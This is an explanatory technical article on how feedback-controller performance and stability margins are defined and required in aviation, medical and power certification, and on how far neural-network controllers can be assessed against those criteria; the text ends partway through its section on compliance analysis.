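# Performance Criteria for Certifying Feedback Controllers, and Whether Learned Controllers Can Meet Them

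## How settling time, overshoot, margins and bandwidth are defined

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures the behaviour of a physical system, compares the measurement with a command, and acts on the system to reduce the difference. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and opens or closes the throttle. Aircraft autopilots, insulin pumps that read a glucose sensor, and the converters that connect solar farms to the grid all contain feedback controllers. A faulty controller can do serious harm, so authorities ask for numerical evidence that it behaves well before it enters service.

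The evidence for certifying a feedback controller rests on a few measures. Settling time and overshoot describe how the system responds to a sudden change of command. Gain margin and phase margin measure how far the real system can differ from the engineer's model before it becomes unstable, and bandwidth measures how quickly a command can change with the system still able to follow it. The theory behind the margins dates to a 1932 paper by Harry Nyquist and developed around controllers with a few adjustable constants. Engineers can now also train a neural network on data to act as the controller, which raises the question of whether such a controller can meet the same criteria, and how anyone would show it.

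Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a patient or a generator. The controller receives the command r and the plant's measured output y, and computes a control signal u, such as a rudder angle or a drug infusion rate. The plant's output changes in response to u, the controller receives the new measurement, and the loop repeats. The loop is closed while the path from the output back to the controller is intact, and open when that path is cut.

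*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) explains that feedback makes the output less sensitive to disturbances and to variation in the components. But feedback can also create an instability that the plant alone does not have. If a correction is late or too strong, it pushes the output past its target, the next correction pushes it too far back, and the oscillation grows.

### The step response

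A step command is an abrupt change from one constant value to another, such as a demand for ten more degrees of bank. Real commands take time to change, but treating the change as instantaneous gives everyone the same test. The step response is the system's output after this command, starting from rest, and four numbers summarise it.

Rise time is the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. Some textbooks use 0 to 100% instead, and Zywno's *Introduction to Control Systems* lists both. Overshoot is the amount by which the output exceeds its final value, as a percentage of that value. If an aircraft banking to a final angle of 10 degrees peaks at 11.6 degrees, the overshoot is 16%. Settling time is the time after which the output stays within a stated band around its final value. The band is usually 2%, but 1% and 5% are also used, and settling times are comparable only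 if they use the same band. The time scale depends on the plant. For a model of a drug spreading between two compartments of the body under constant infusion, Åström and Murray compute a settling time of 39 minutes.

Steady-state error is the difference between command and output once the output has stopped changing. A proportional controller, whose signal is the error multiplied by a gain, usually leaves some error. Åström and Murray apply proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 to a plant that responds to a constant input with an equal output, after a lag. The remaining errors for a unit step are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, as given by 1/(1 + gain). Raising the gain shrinks the error but makes the response more oscillatory, and for this plant a gain of 8 produces a steady oscillation. The usual remedy is to add integral action, which responds to the error accumulated over time. The accumulated sum stops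 changing only when the error is zero, so a stable loop has no error in steady state.

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, so the rise time, percentage overshoot and settling time do not depend on the size of the step. In a nonlinear system, these measures can depend on step size, and when they do, the results of a single step test apply only to steps of the size tested.

One family of systems gives these quantities in closed form and serves as a reference for the rest. A second-order system has two parameters: the natural frequency ω₀, in radians per second, which sets the speed, and the damping ratio ζ, which sets the shape. Its transfer function, the ratio of output to input as a function of a complex variable s, is

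ω₀² / (s² + 2ζω₀s + ω₀²).

Substituting s = iω gives the response to a sine wave of frequency ω. The magnitude of the resulting complex number is the gain, or ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude, and its angle is the phase, the amount by which the output wave leads or lags the input wave. For a damping ratio between 0 and 1 the step response oscillates as it decays, and

overshoot = e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)), settling time (2%) ≈ 4/(ζω₀).

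The overshoot depends only on ζ and is 16% at ζ = 0.5, 4% at ζ = 0.71 and zero at ζ = 1. The settling-time formula comes from the decaying envelope e^(−ζω₀t) around the oscillation, which falls to about 2% when the exponent reaches −4. These formulas are also useful for systems above second order, because the slowest and least damped oscillation often dominates the response of such systems.

### The loop transfer function and its margins

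The step response describes the closed loop, but stability margins come from the same loop with the feedback path cut. A sine wave injected on one side of the cut passes through the controller C and the plant P in series and returns on the other side. The loop transfer function is the product L(s) = P(s)C(s). At frequency ω, the magnitude of L(iω) is the wave's gain and the angle of L(iω) is its phase shift, apart from the sign reversal where the controller subtracts the output from the command.

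If L(iω) equals −1 at some frequency, the sign reversal turns the returning wave into an exact copy of the injected one. If the engineer then removed the injected signal and joined the two ends, the oscillation would sustain itself. The critical point is therefore −1, which corresponds to a gain of one and a lag of 180°. To apply Nyquist's criterion, the engineer plots L(iω) in the complex plane for all positive and negative frequencies. If L is itself stable, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve makes no net encirclement of −1. If L has unstable parts, as with an aircraft that would diverge without its controller, the curve must circle −1 counterclockwise once for each of them.

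A small change can make a stable loop unstable if its curve passes close to −1, and the margins measure how close it passes. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. It equals the reciprocal of the gain at the phase crossover frequency, where the phase of L reaches −180°. A loop with a gain of 0.25 at that frequency has a gain margin of 4, or about 12 dB (20 times the base-10 logarithm of 4).

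Gain margins can also have a lower limit. Åström and Murray give the loop L(s) = 3(s+6)²/(s(s+1)²), which is stable at its nominal gain. Its Nyquist curve crosses the negative real axis at −12 and −4.5, so multiplying the gain by any factor between 1/12 and 1/4.5 makes the curve encircle the critical point and the loop unstable. An actuator that loses four fifths of its effectiveness would reduce the gain to 1/5 of its value, which is within this range. For this reason, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define the gain margin as a pair of limits, one above 1 and one below.

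The phase margin is the extra phase lag that brings the loop to the edge of instability. It equals 180° plus the (negative) phase of L at the gain crossover frequency, where the gain of L equals one. Simple models leave out many sources of extra lag, such as filters, actuators and processor computing time.

Computing time acts as a pure delay, which leaves the amplitude of a wave alone and adds a lag of ω times the delay, in radians. Hence the delay margin, the shortest extra delay that destabilises the loop:

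delay margin = phase margin in radians / gain crossover frequency.

If a loop has several gain crossovers, this calculation is done at each, and the smallest result is the delay margin. For the same phase margin, a faster loop tolerates less delay. A phase margin of 60° corresponds to a delay of just over one second at a crossover of 1 rad/s, but only about ten milliseconds at 100 rad/s.

Bandwidth returns to the closed loop. Åström and Murray define it as the frequency at which the gain from command to output has fallen to 1/√2, or 71%, of its value for a constant command. That is a fall of 3 dB. The output follows slower commands nearly in full and faster ones only in part. For the second-order system the bandwidth is

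ω₀ √(1 − 2ζ² + √((1 − 2ζ²)² + 1)),

which gives 1.27ω₀ at ζ = 0.5. Other definitions exist, and some aircraft specifications use one based on phase, so a bandwidth figure means little without its definition.

High bandwidth also makes a controller depend on frequencies where the model is less certain. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model a designer would use. On their normalised scale, the model fits well up to 2 or 3 rad/s, but above that the drives scatter in both gain and phase. Seiler and colleagues judge that a phase margin of 45° might be enough for a controller with a bandwidth below that range, but not for one with a bandwidth above it.

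### A worked example

A motor that turns an antenna under proportional control could have the loop transfer function L(s) = 4/(s(s+2)). Closing the loop gives the transfer function L/(1+L) = 4/(s² + 2s + 4). Matching this with the second-order form gives ω₀² = 4, so ω₀ = 2 rad/s, and 2ζω₀ = 2, so ζ = 0.5.

The overshoot is e^(−1.81), or 16%. The settling-time formula gives 4/(0.5 × 2) = 4 s, and solving the response exactly gives 4.04 s. The steady-state gain is 4/4 = 1, so a constant command produces no steady-state error. The bandwidth is 1.27 × 2, about 2.5 rad/s.

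The phase margin is measured at the frequency where the gain of L equals one, which requires ω√(ω²+4) = 4. Squaring gives ω⁴ + 4ω² − 16 = 0, whose positive solution is ω² = 2.47, or ω = 1.57 rad/s. The phase there is −90° − arctan(1.57/2) = −128°, so the phase margin is 52°, or 0.905 rad. Dividing this by 1.57 rad/s gives a delay margin of 0.58 s. The phase stays above −180° at every finite frequency, so the gain margin is infinite, and in this model no increase in gain would make the loop unstable.

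No real motor behaves that way, because its actuator takes time to respond. Suppose the actuator has a time constant of 0.1 s, which multiplies the loop by 1/(0.1s + 1). The phase then reaches −180° where (ω/2)(0.1ω) = 1, at ω = √20 = 4.47 rad/s. The gain there is 4/(4.47 × 4.90 × 1.095) = 4/24, so the gain margin is 6, or 15.6 dB. The gain crossover moves slightly, to 1.56 rad/s, where the phase is −90° − 37.9° − 8.9°, so the phase margin falls to 43°.

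| | Without actuator lag | With 0.1 s actuator lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 16% | 25% |
| Settling time (2%) | 4.0 s | 4.4 s |
| Closed-loop bandwidth | 2.5 rad/s | 2.7 rad/s |
| Gain margin (upper limit) | none | 6 (15.6 dB) |
| Phase margin | 52° | 43° |
| Delay margin | 0.58 s | 0.48 s |
| Disk margin α (explained below) | 0.89 | 0.70 |

A lag forty times shorter than the settling time has made the unlimited gain margin finite and raised the overshoot by half. The bandwidth has also risen slightly, because the less damped loop amplifies commands near its natural frequency, so a comparison based on bandwidth alone would favor the worse loop.

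### Why engineers need both kinds of measure

The step response describes the nominal plant, meaning the plant as modeled or, in a test, the one specimen on the bench. Margins describe what happens when the plant differs from the nominal one, for example because the aircraft is heavier, the patient is more sensitive to insulin, or the processor is slower.

A loop with almost no tolerance of delay can still have an excellent simulated step response, so the problem can't be detected from that response alone. For example, the loop L(s) = 100/s has no overshoot, settles in 0.04 s, and has a phase margin of 90° and an unlimited gain margin, but a delay of 0.016 s makes it unstable.

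Margins also cannot replace a check of the step response. In simple loops the two are closely related, and engineers often estimate the damping ratio by dividing the phase margin in degrees by 100. For the worked example, this gives 0.52, while the true value is 0.5. Åström and Murray construct a loop for which the estimate fails. Its gain margin is 266 and its phase margin is 70°, both above the ranges they call reasonable, which are 2 to 5 and 30° to 60°. Yet one of its oscillatory modes has a damping ratio of 0.014, and its step response rings strongly.

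The same loop also shows a weakness of the gain and phase margins. Its Nyquist curve comes within 0.27 of the critical point, while Åström and Murray recommend a distance of at least 0.5. The gain margin depends only on where the curve crosses the real axis, and the phase margin only on where it crosses the unit circle, but this curve comes closest to the critical point between those crossings.

### The disk margin

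A real plant rarely differs from its model in gain alone or phase alone. The disk margin covers both at once. Seiler and colleagues multiply the loop transfer function by a complex number f, which stands for the mismatch between model and plant. The value f = 1 means no mismatch, a positive real f changes only the gain, and an f of magnitude one changes only the phase. Every other f changes both. They then collect the allowed mismatches in a set:

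D(α, σ) = all f = (1 + ½(1−σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1+σ)δ), where δ is any complex number with |δ| < α.

The set is usually a disk in the complex plane that contains the point 1, and the number α sets its size. A positive skew σ shifts the disk toward gain increases, and a negative σ shifts it toward gain decreases. For a chosen σ, the disk margin is the largest α for which the closed loop stays stable for every f in the set.

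With σ = 0 the gain can rise and fall by the same factor, which is a sensible choice when nobody knows which direction is likelier. The expression simplifies to f = (2+δ)/(2−δ). Setting δ = α and δ = −α gives the points where the disk meets the real axis, and with them the guaranteed gain range:

from (2−α)/(2+α) to (2+α)/(2−α).

For phase, the edge of the disk meets the unit circle at an angle whose cosine is (4−α²)/(4+α²), so the guaranteed phase margin is

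2·arctan(α/2).

A disk margin of 2/3 therefore guarantees a gain margin of a factor of 2 (6 dB) in either direction and a phase margin of 37°. A disk margin of 1 guarantees a factor of 3 (9.5 dB) and 53°. The loop's separate gain and phase margins may be larger than these lower bounds.

Computing the disk margin takes one sweep over frequency. Seiler and colleagues prove that the margin equals the reciprocal of the peak of |S + (σ−1)/2|, where S = 1/(1+L) is the loop's sensitivity function. For σ = 0, this is the smallest value of 2|1+L|/|1−L|. For σ = 1, it is the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve to −1, which was 0.27 in Åström and Murray's example.

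The worked loop with actuator lag has a disk margin of 0.70, reached at 1.9 rad/s. This guarantees stability for a gain change of up to a factor of 2.1 or a phase change of up to 39°, but not for both at full size at once. The separate gain and phase margins are larger, at a factor of 6 and 43°, but they give no guarantee when gain and phase change together. If the plant already has 30° of extra lag, the disk margin still guarantees stability for gain increases up to a factor of 1.6.

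Another loop from Seiler and colleagues, L(s) = 25/(s³+10s²+10s+10), shows how misleading separate gain and phase margins can be. It becomes unstable if its gain alone grows by a factor of 3.6 or its phase alone lags by a further 29°. Its disk margin is 0.46, and their method also finds a combined change that destabilises it, f = 1.128 − 0.483i, which is a 23% gain increase with a 23° lag. The lag is somewhat smaller than the phase margin, but the gain increase is less than a tenth of what the gain margin appears to permit. They also describe a seventh-order loop with a textbook phase margin of 45° and gain limits of 0.2 and 2.1, whose Nyquist curve passes so near −1 that a small combined change in gain and phase destabilises it.

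Single-loop margins can be even more misleading when a plant has several inputs. Seiler and colleagues revisit a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two control inputs. Testing one input at a time, with the other at its nominal value, gives an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. But reducing the gain at one input by 10% while raising it at the other by 10% makes the satellite unstable. A disk margin that allows independent mismatches at both inputs reveals this sensitivity, because it is just under 0.1, equivalent to about 10% in gain.

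How much this matters depends on how the controller was designed. Seiler and colleagues point out that controllers designed by hand, with graphs, had too few adjustable constants to combine large separate gain and phase margins with a curve that passes near −1. Automated design over a rich class of controllers can produce that combination, because an optimiser may improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to a simultaneous change in gain and phase. Their remark concerns computer-based design in general, but neural networks are about as rich a class as control engineers use.

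### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output through layers of simple operations that depend on thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. Like any other controller in a feedback loop, it takes in measurements and outputs a control signal. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy.

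Reinforcement learning (RL) produces such a network by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) describes the process for four common algorithms. At each time step, the network applies a control signal to a plant, usually simulated, and the simulation returns the new state and a reward, a number that scores the result. In the DDPG algorithm, a second network, the critic, is trained to estimate the total future reward that follows from a given control signal in a given state. Training then adjusts the first network's parameters so that it produces signals with higher estimates, and the cycle repeats.

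Agyei and colleagues use the negative of a classical control cost, −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu), as the reward. The vector x holds the plant's state and the accumulated tracking error, u is the control signal, and the matrices Q and R set how heavily each counts. The linear quadratic integral controller, a standard design, minimises the same cost by solving an equation from a known linear model, whereas the learned controllers have to approach the minimum by experiment. For a simulated chemical reactor, training takes 800 episodes of 25 s, or 200,000 steps of 0.1 s, which is about five and a half hours of simulated time. The connections between the controller network's two hidden layers of 64 units alone account for 4,096 parameters, compared with three in total for the common industrial controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms.

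That reward includes neither overshoot nor any stability margin. Agyei and colleagues measure them after training, using much the same definitions as above: rise time from 10% to 90%, settling to within 2%, gain margin in decibels, and delay margin as phase margin divided by crossover frequency.

In imitation learning, an engineer records an expert's behaviour as many pairs of measurements and control signals, then trains the network to reproduce the signal from the measurements. The expert may be a human pilot or an existing controller that is too slow or too large for the target computer. Training minimises the average mismatch over the recorded situations. In service, small errors can move the plant into situations that the recording does not include, where training has not constrained the network's output. A close match to a well-behaved expert therefore does not prove that the closed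 loop has the expert's margins.

However the controller is trained, the engineer must decide what happens to its parameters afterwards. In a frozen controller, they stay fixed once it enters service. A frozen controller can still have memory, such as a running record of past measurements, just as a classical controller with integral action stores the accumulated error. But the rule that turns measurements and memory into a control signal does not change. Engineers therefore analyse and test the same controller that enters service, and a result obtained before approval remains valid as long as the plant stays within the range they considered. A frozen network can still be nonlinear, and a nonlinear network has no transfer function of its own, so the margins above apply to it only through an approximation.

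An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters in service, typically to follow wear, damage or differences between patients. Each update alters the loop, so margins computed before an update may not hold after it. Adaptation also adds a second feedback path, because the updates depend on the measured output and the output depends on the updated parameters. This outer loop can become unstable even if every parameter setting would give a stable response when held fixed. Evidence for an adaptive controller therefore has to cover the update rule as well as the initial parameters.

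## What certification documents require and how compliance is shown

The measures in the previous section become requirements when an authority or a buyer sets required values for them. Regulations on control systems bind everyone who applies for approval, but they are often general, such as a rule that an aircraft must be free of a certain kind of instability. The numbers tend to appear in guidance, industry standards or purchase contracts, which carry less legal force or bind fewer people. The applicant proposes a means of compliance, which is the analysis, inspection or test that will show that the product meets the requirement, and the authority decides whether to accept it.

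### Airliners

Section 25.629 of the US aviation regulations requires manufacturers of large civil aircraft to show that their aircraft are free of aeroelastic instability. The best-known form is flutter, in which a vibrating wing or tail draws energy from the airflow and the vibration grows. A feedback controller can cause a similar instability when its sensors pick up the structure's vibration and it responds by moving the control surfaces in a way that amplifies the vibration.

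The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives minimum stability margins for structural modes, the natural patterns in which an airframe vibrates, in Advisory Circular 25.629-1C, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024). In any single feedback loop, these modes should have a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least ±60°.

These margins apply when nothing has failed and the aircraft is flying no faster than its design dive speed, the highest speed used in its structural design. Above that speed the margins may decrease linearly, reaching zero at the edge of an envelope that extends 15% further in airspeed. At that edge the loop only has to be stable with its nominal gain and phase. If a failure would significantly change a loop's gain or phase, the manufacturer should show by analysis that the aircraft remains stable, but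 no particular margin is necessary. This requirement does not apply to failures that are extremely improbable, which the FAA equates with less than once in a billion flight hours.

The circular is voluntary guidance. Only the requirement to be free of instability is law. A manufacturer may use other criteria if it justifies them technically, and the FAA may ask for more evidence if it finds that following the circular would not satisfy the regulation. A manufacturer whose controller has no gain or phase margin in the ordinary sense could therefore still apply for approval, but it would have to justify a substitute. The circular does not cover the slower motions of the aircraft as a rigid body, such as pitching and rolling. The most detailed margins for those motions come from military purchasing.

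### The military margin table

MIL-F-9490D is the US Air Force's 1975 specification for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft. The stability margins it requires depend on the frequency of the motion and the aircraft's speed. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (Townsend and Raymond, 1975) reproduces and explains each requirement.

| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | At the limit airspeed | At 1.15 times the limit airspeed |
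|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° | stable at nominal gain and phase |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first structural mode | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | stable at nominal gain and phase |
| Above the first structural mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° | stable at nominal gain and phase |

Below the minimum operating speed, the required gain margin is 6 dB at every frequency, and no phase margin is required. The margins apply to both increases and decreases in gain or phase. The margins must hold for the least favourable centre of gravity, mass distribution and external load. In an aircraft with several loops, engineers vary the gain or phase of one feedback path while holding all the others at their nominal values.

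The antenna motor from the previous section can serve as an example, although it is not an aircraft. With its actuator lag of a tenth of a second included, it oscillates at about 0.3 Hz, which puts it in the middle row. Its gain margin of 15.6 dB is ample, but its phase margin of 43° is 2° below the required 45°. Without the lag, the phase margin is 52° and the loop passes, so compliance depends on whether the engineer modelled the lag.

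MIL-DTL-9490E and AS94900 succeeded the specification, and the copy of the AS94900 table in Lotterio (2022), *Develop a Method of Compliance to Support Certification of Advanced Flight Controls*, has the same values as the original. SAE International, an engineering society, published AS94900 as *Aerospace* (2007), which describes most of its content as industry "best practice". A contractor needs the buyer's specific approval before using some of the other approaches it covers.

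Townsend and Raymond justify the numbers by pointing to earlier successful aircraft programmes, which used values in the same range. The two engineers consider the numbers the minimum for largely trouble-free service. For a stationary aircraft, one of their references recommends the 6 dB that the specification adopted, but another recommends 12 dB.

They also explain what the margins have to absorb:

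- errors in the mathematical model of the aircraft and its control system
- changes in the hardware caused by manufacturing tolerances, wear, ageing, weather and minor failures
- mistakes in calibration, installation and adjustment during maintenance

Models and tests are less accurate at high frequency, so the required margins are larger there. The required margins are smaller at the limit airspeed because the Air Force was willing to accept less stability outside the normal operating range. Townsend and Raymond add that small modifications accumulate over years of service and can change the margins significantly, so a new design should allow for them.

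Two manufacturers checked the specification against aircraft they had already built. In *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977), Northrop reports that its YF-17 fighter prototype met the margin requirement only in part, but rates the requirement as good. Lockheed reports that its C-5A transport met it in full, but rates it as too strict. Northrop also lists the margins as a subject for further research, particularly real-time simulation of structural vibration coupled to the control system. The ratings are the manufacturers' own judgments, but they suggest that a single table did not suit a small fighter and a very large transport equally well.

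Like the FAA's guidance, the table specifies gain and phase margins separately, so a loop can comply and still be fragile to simultaneous changes in both. The fragile seventh-order loop from Seiler and colleagues would pass the middle row, with gain limits of −14 dB and +6.4 dB and a phase margin of 45°. A symmetric disk margin of 0.83 is sufficient for the middle row because it guarantees 45° of phase margin and 7.7 dB of gain margin, but passing that row does not guarantee a disk margin of any useful size.

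### Settling time and overshoot as accuracy requirements

MIL-F-9490D also limits the aircraft's time response, but it seldom uses the textbook terms. In smooth air, an autopilot in attitude-hold mode must keep the pitch angle within 0.5° of the reference and the roll angle within 1°. After a 5° disturbance, fighters must reach this accuracy within 3 seconds of engagement, and other aircraft within 5 seconds, and then maintain it.

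This is a settling-time requirement. Half a degree is 10% of a 5° disturbance, so the band is 10% in pitch and, by the same calculation, 20% in roll. The envelope from the previous section, e^(−ζω₀t), falls to 10% when ζω₀t = 2.3, so settling in pitch within 3 seconds requires ζω₀ of at least 0.77 per second. A second-order system that just meets this requirement settles to within the more common 2% band in 4/0.77, or about 5.2 seconds.

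The wording fixes the size of the disturbance and the permitted error in degrees, so an engineer can test any controller against it, including a nonlinear one that has no transfer function. If the system is nonlinear, however, the result covers only a disturbance of that size.

Overshoot limits also appear in physical units. When the pilot selects a new heading, the aircraft may pass it by at most 1.5° with the flaps up and 2.5° with the flaps down. A fixed limit is much stricter relative to the size of the turn when the turn is large, since 1.5° is less than 2% of a 90° turn but 15% of a 10° turn. When the aircraft captures the radio beam that guides it to the runway centreline, the overshoot limit is half a degree.

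The motions that the autopilot controls need a damping ratio of at least 0.3 unless a more specific figure applies. By the second-order formula, a ratio of 0.3 would allow an overshoot of 37%, so the damping requirement alone protects only weakly against overshoot. The specification does not set a response time for some functions. For example, the contractor must propose a suitable time for recovering a commanded airspeed, because that time depends on the aircraft and its mission.

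Lockheed judged the attitude-hold requirement to be about right. It considered the requirement for selecting a heading too lenient, although the C-5A met both.

### Bandwidth, phase delay and pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot who watches the aircraft's attitude and moves the stick to correct it is a feedback controller too. The pilot's loop surrounds the automatic one, so its plant is the aircraft and the flight control system. If the aircraft responds late, this outer loop can oscillate, even though the aircraft would be stable if the pilot let go. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). Good margins in the automatic loop do not rule it out, because they do not measure the lag between the stick and the aircraft's response.

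The Neal-Smith criterion, as Lotterio describes it, predicts PIO by modeling a pilot tracking a pitch target as an adjustable gain, an adjustable filter and a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds. The engineer adjusts the gain and filter until the combined pilot-aircraft loop reaches a set bandwidth, 3.5 rad/s for demanding tasks and 2.5 rad/s for landing. The aircraft scores badly if the pilot model has to compensate heavily or if the combined loop still has a high resonant peak. The result depends on the bandwidth chosen for the task, and Lotterio objects that real pilots often accept slower tracking when an aircraft is difficult.

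The bandwidth criterion needs no pilot model. The US military uses it for fixed-wing aircraft in its flying-qualities standard MIL-STD-1797, and the rotorcraft standard ADS-33 has the same basic definitions. The engineer measures or computes the frequency response from the stick force to the attitude, and finds two frequencies:

- the phase bandwidth, where the phase is −135°, which leaves a pilot who acts as a pure gain a phase margin of 45°
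- the gain bandwidth, where the gain is 6 dB higher than at the frequency where the phase reaches −180°, which leaves the same pilot a gain margin of 6 dB

In Lotterio's account, the bandwidth for pitch and roll attitude is the lower of the two. Unlike the −3 dB bandwidth of the previous section, it is an estimate of how fast the pilot can track without coming close to instability.

The second measure, phase delay, describes how steeply the phase falls beyond −180°. If ω₁₈₀ is the frequency where the phase is −180°, and Δφ is the further phase lag, in radians, between ω₁₈₀ and 2ω₁₈₀, then

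phase delay = Δφ / (2ω₁₈₀).

Filters, actuators and computing time all add phase lag. When the phase curve is steep, a pilot who works only slightly faster loses a lot of phase margin, and good tracking can turn into oscillation with little warning.

A simple roll model shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose the response from stick to bank angle is K·e^(−τs)/(s(0.5s + 1)), with a delay τ of 0.1 seconds. The phase reaches −135° at 1.48 rad/s, and the gain bandwidth is higher, so the bandwidth is 1.48 rad/s. The phase reaches −180° at 4.33 rad/s and falls another 37° by 8.66 rad/s, which gives a phase delay of 0.074 seconds. If the delay doubles to 0.2 seconds, the bandwidth falls by less than a fifth, to 1.21 rad/s, but the phase delay almost doubles, to 0.145 seconds.

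The standards plot bandwidth against phase delay and divide the chart into handling levels. Level 1 handling is satisfactory without improvement, Level 2 handling has deficiencies that warrant improvement, and Level 3 handling has deficiencies that require it. ADS-33 sets boundaries between these levels for pitch, roll and yaw. On the fixed-wing pitch chart for take-off and landing, phase delay dominates above about 0.14 seconds, so more bandwidth does little to improve the predicted level.

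A third measure is the difference between the largest and smallest gain from stick force to pitch rate over the frequencies pilots use. A difference above 9 dB is associated with a tendency for the nose to bob, and a difference above 12 dB with moderate PIO if the bandwidth is also low. An older specification, MIL-F-8785C, limits the delay itself to 0.10 seconds for Level 1, 0.20 for Level 2 and 0.25 for Level 3. The time a processor takes to evaluate a neural network would count toward this delay.

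Lotterio recommends that the FAA adopt the bandwidth criterion as its reference for predicting handling, including for new aircraft that fly on both wings and rotors. The FAA sponsored this research, but the recommendation is not FAA policy. He acknowledges that the criterion can give a misleadingly low bandwidth when the gain changes little with frequency, and that it sets no upper limit on bandwidth, so an aircraft that responds too abruptly can still meet it.

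The criterion is attractive for learned controllers because the engineer can apply it without knowing how the controller works. Lotterio notes that the necessary data are fairly easy to measure in flight. But if the controller is nonlinear, the engineer has to repeat the measurement with small and large stick movements.

### Medical devices and power equipment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose and anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) names response time, settling time, relative overshoot, steady-state deviation and tracking error as measures of performance. It sets no limits for them, so the manufacturer specifies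 values that make sense for the treatment, then shows that the device meets them and that those values are adequate for safe use. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law.

A universal limit is hard to write for these devices because the plant is a patient. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and one patient's response can change as an illness progresses or when a doctor gives a second drug. The FDA therefore asks for evidence under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, including sensor noise, actuator failure and changes in other treatments.

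The guidance mentions gain and phase margins only as an example of an analysis that suits "linear processes". A manufacturer that relies on them should explain why they apply to its device, how simplifying assumptions affect the results, and how the device's safety features compensate for what the analysis leaves out. These features include limits on the dose and its rate of change, and a fallback mode that takes over after a fault. The FDA thus accepts an imperfect analysis if other protections make up for its limitations. The guidance makes no specific recommendations for machine learning in these devices, and a later section covers that subject.

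In July 2026 the FDA published *Computation of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controller Response Metrics*, a program that calculates the measures. The user supplies a record of the controlled variable, such as blood pressure, with the target and the times of any disturbances. The program returns rise time, percentage overshoot, settling time and steady-state error, as well as measures of bias and fluctuation first developed for drug infusion pumps. It works with data from simulations, bench tests, animals or patients. It requires no information about the controller, so developers can use it on a neural network without modifying the program.

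Researchers tried the measures on controllers that restore blood pressure by infusing fluid. They compared a slow and a fast controller in eleven anaesthetised pigs and in 11,000 simulated subjects. If a subject's blood pressure never settles, the program returns no settling time. The FDA notes that developers may report the proportion of subjects for whom the program could compute a settling time. This matters because an average over only the subjects who settled would hide the worst cases. The program has no pass mark for any measure, and its developers have evaluated it only for fluid infusion.

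Power engineering has both documents that define tests and documents that set numerical requirements. IEEE 421.2 is a guide to testing excitation systems, which regulate a generator's voltage through the current in its field winding. It covers rise time, overshoot and settling time after a small voltage step, as well as gain margin, phase margin and bandwidth. It mainly gives manufacturers and utilities common definitions and test methods, while contracts and grid rules set the binding values. IEEE 2800 applies to solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect to the transmission grid through power electronics. It sets numerical requirements for how quickly a plant responds and settles after certain changes in voltage or frequency, and for how well it damps the response. These requirements cover behaviour at the grid connection rather than margins inside the control loop, and they become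 binding when a grid operator or regulator adopts them.

A learned controller could therefore have to meet very different requirements depending on its use. A supplier of military flight controls has to show specific margins, a medical manufacturer has to justify the response limits it chose, and the owner of a solar farm has to meet response times at the point of connection.

### From linear analysis to flight test

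Developers usually show compliance through a sequence of steps, each of which checks some of the assumptions made in the one before. Lotterio describes the sequence for fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's stick controls the control surfaces through a computer. Medical developers use a similar sequence, with animal and clinical studies in place of flight tests.

In linear analysis, engineers linearise the aircraft model at many operating points, each a combination of speed, altitude, loading and configuration. They confirm that every motion of the closed loop dies away, then open the loop at one actuator at a time, keeping the other loops closed, and read off the gain and phase margins. Lotterio favours the Nichols plot, which shows loop gain in decibels against phase. The engineer draws a forbidden zone around the critical point, at 0 dB and −180°, and the loop passes if its curve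 stays outside. Because the zone also covers combinations of gain and phase, this test can reject some loops that would pass separate gain and phase tests.

This step assumes a known linear controller. The FAA notes that the usual flutter methods are for linear systems, and it expects the analysis to include the equations of the control laws. A classical controller often changes its gains with speed and altitude, but the rule for changing them is known, and an engineer can write down the controller's transfer function at each operating point. A nonlinear neural network has no transfer function of its own. Results at two operating points also do not guarantee anything about the points between them, where a network's behaviour may change in ways a simple gain schedule would not allow.

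For the sensitivity analysis, engineers next vary the properties of the aircraft and its equipment within their expected tolerances and repeat the calculation. Lotterio's example is an aircraft that is unstable in pitch. A slower actuator reduces the phase margin and how much the gain can rise. A less effective elevator leaves the phase curve unchanged but brings the loop closer to the lower gain limit, below which the controller is too weak to stabilise the aircraft. For failures and unfavourable tolerances, engineers use a smaller forbidden zone.

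Under MIL-F-9490D, a contractor can also use such an analysis to replace the margins in the table, if the buyer agrees. The contractor estimates how far gain and phase may drift in service, chooses how improbable an exceedance must be, and derives the required margins. These must be at least half of the table's values, so a 45° requirement can be reduced to no less than 22.5°. A manufacturer that knows its plant well can therefore qualify for smaller margins. The analysis usually still assumes a known linear controller, because each repetition uses the same linear calculation.

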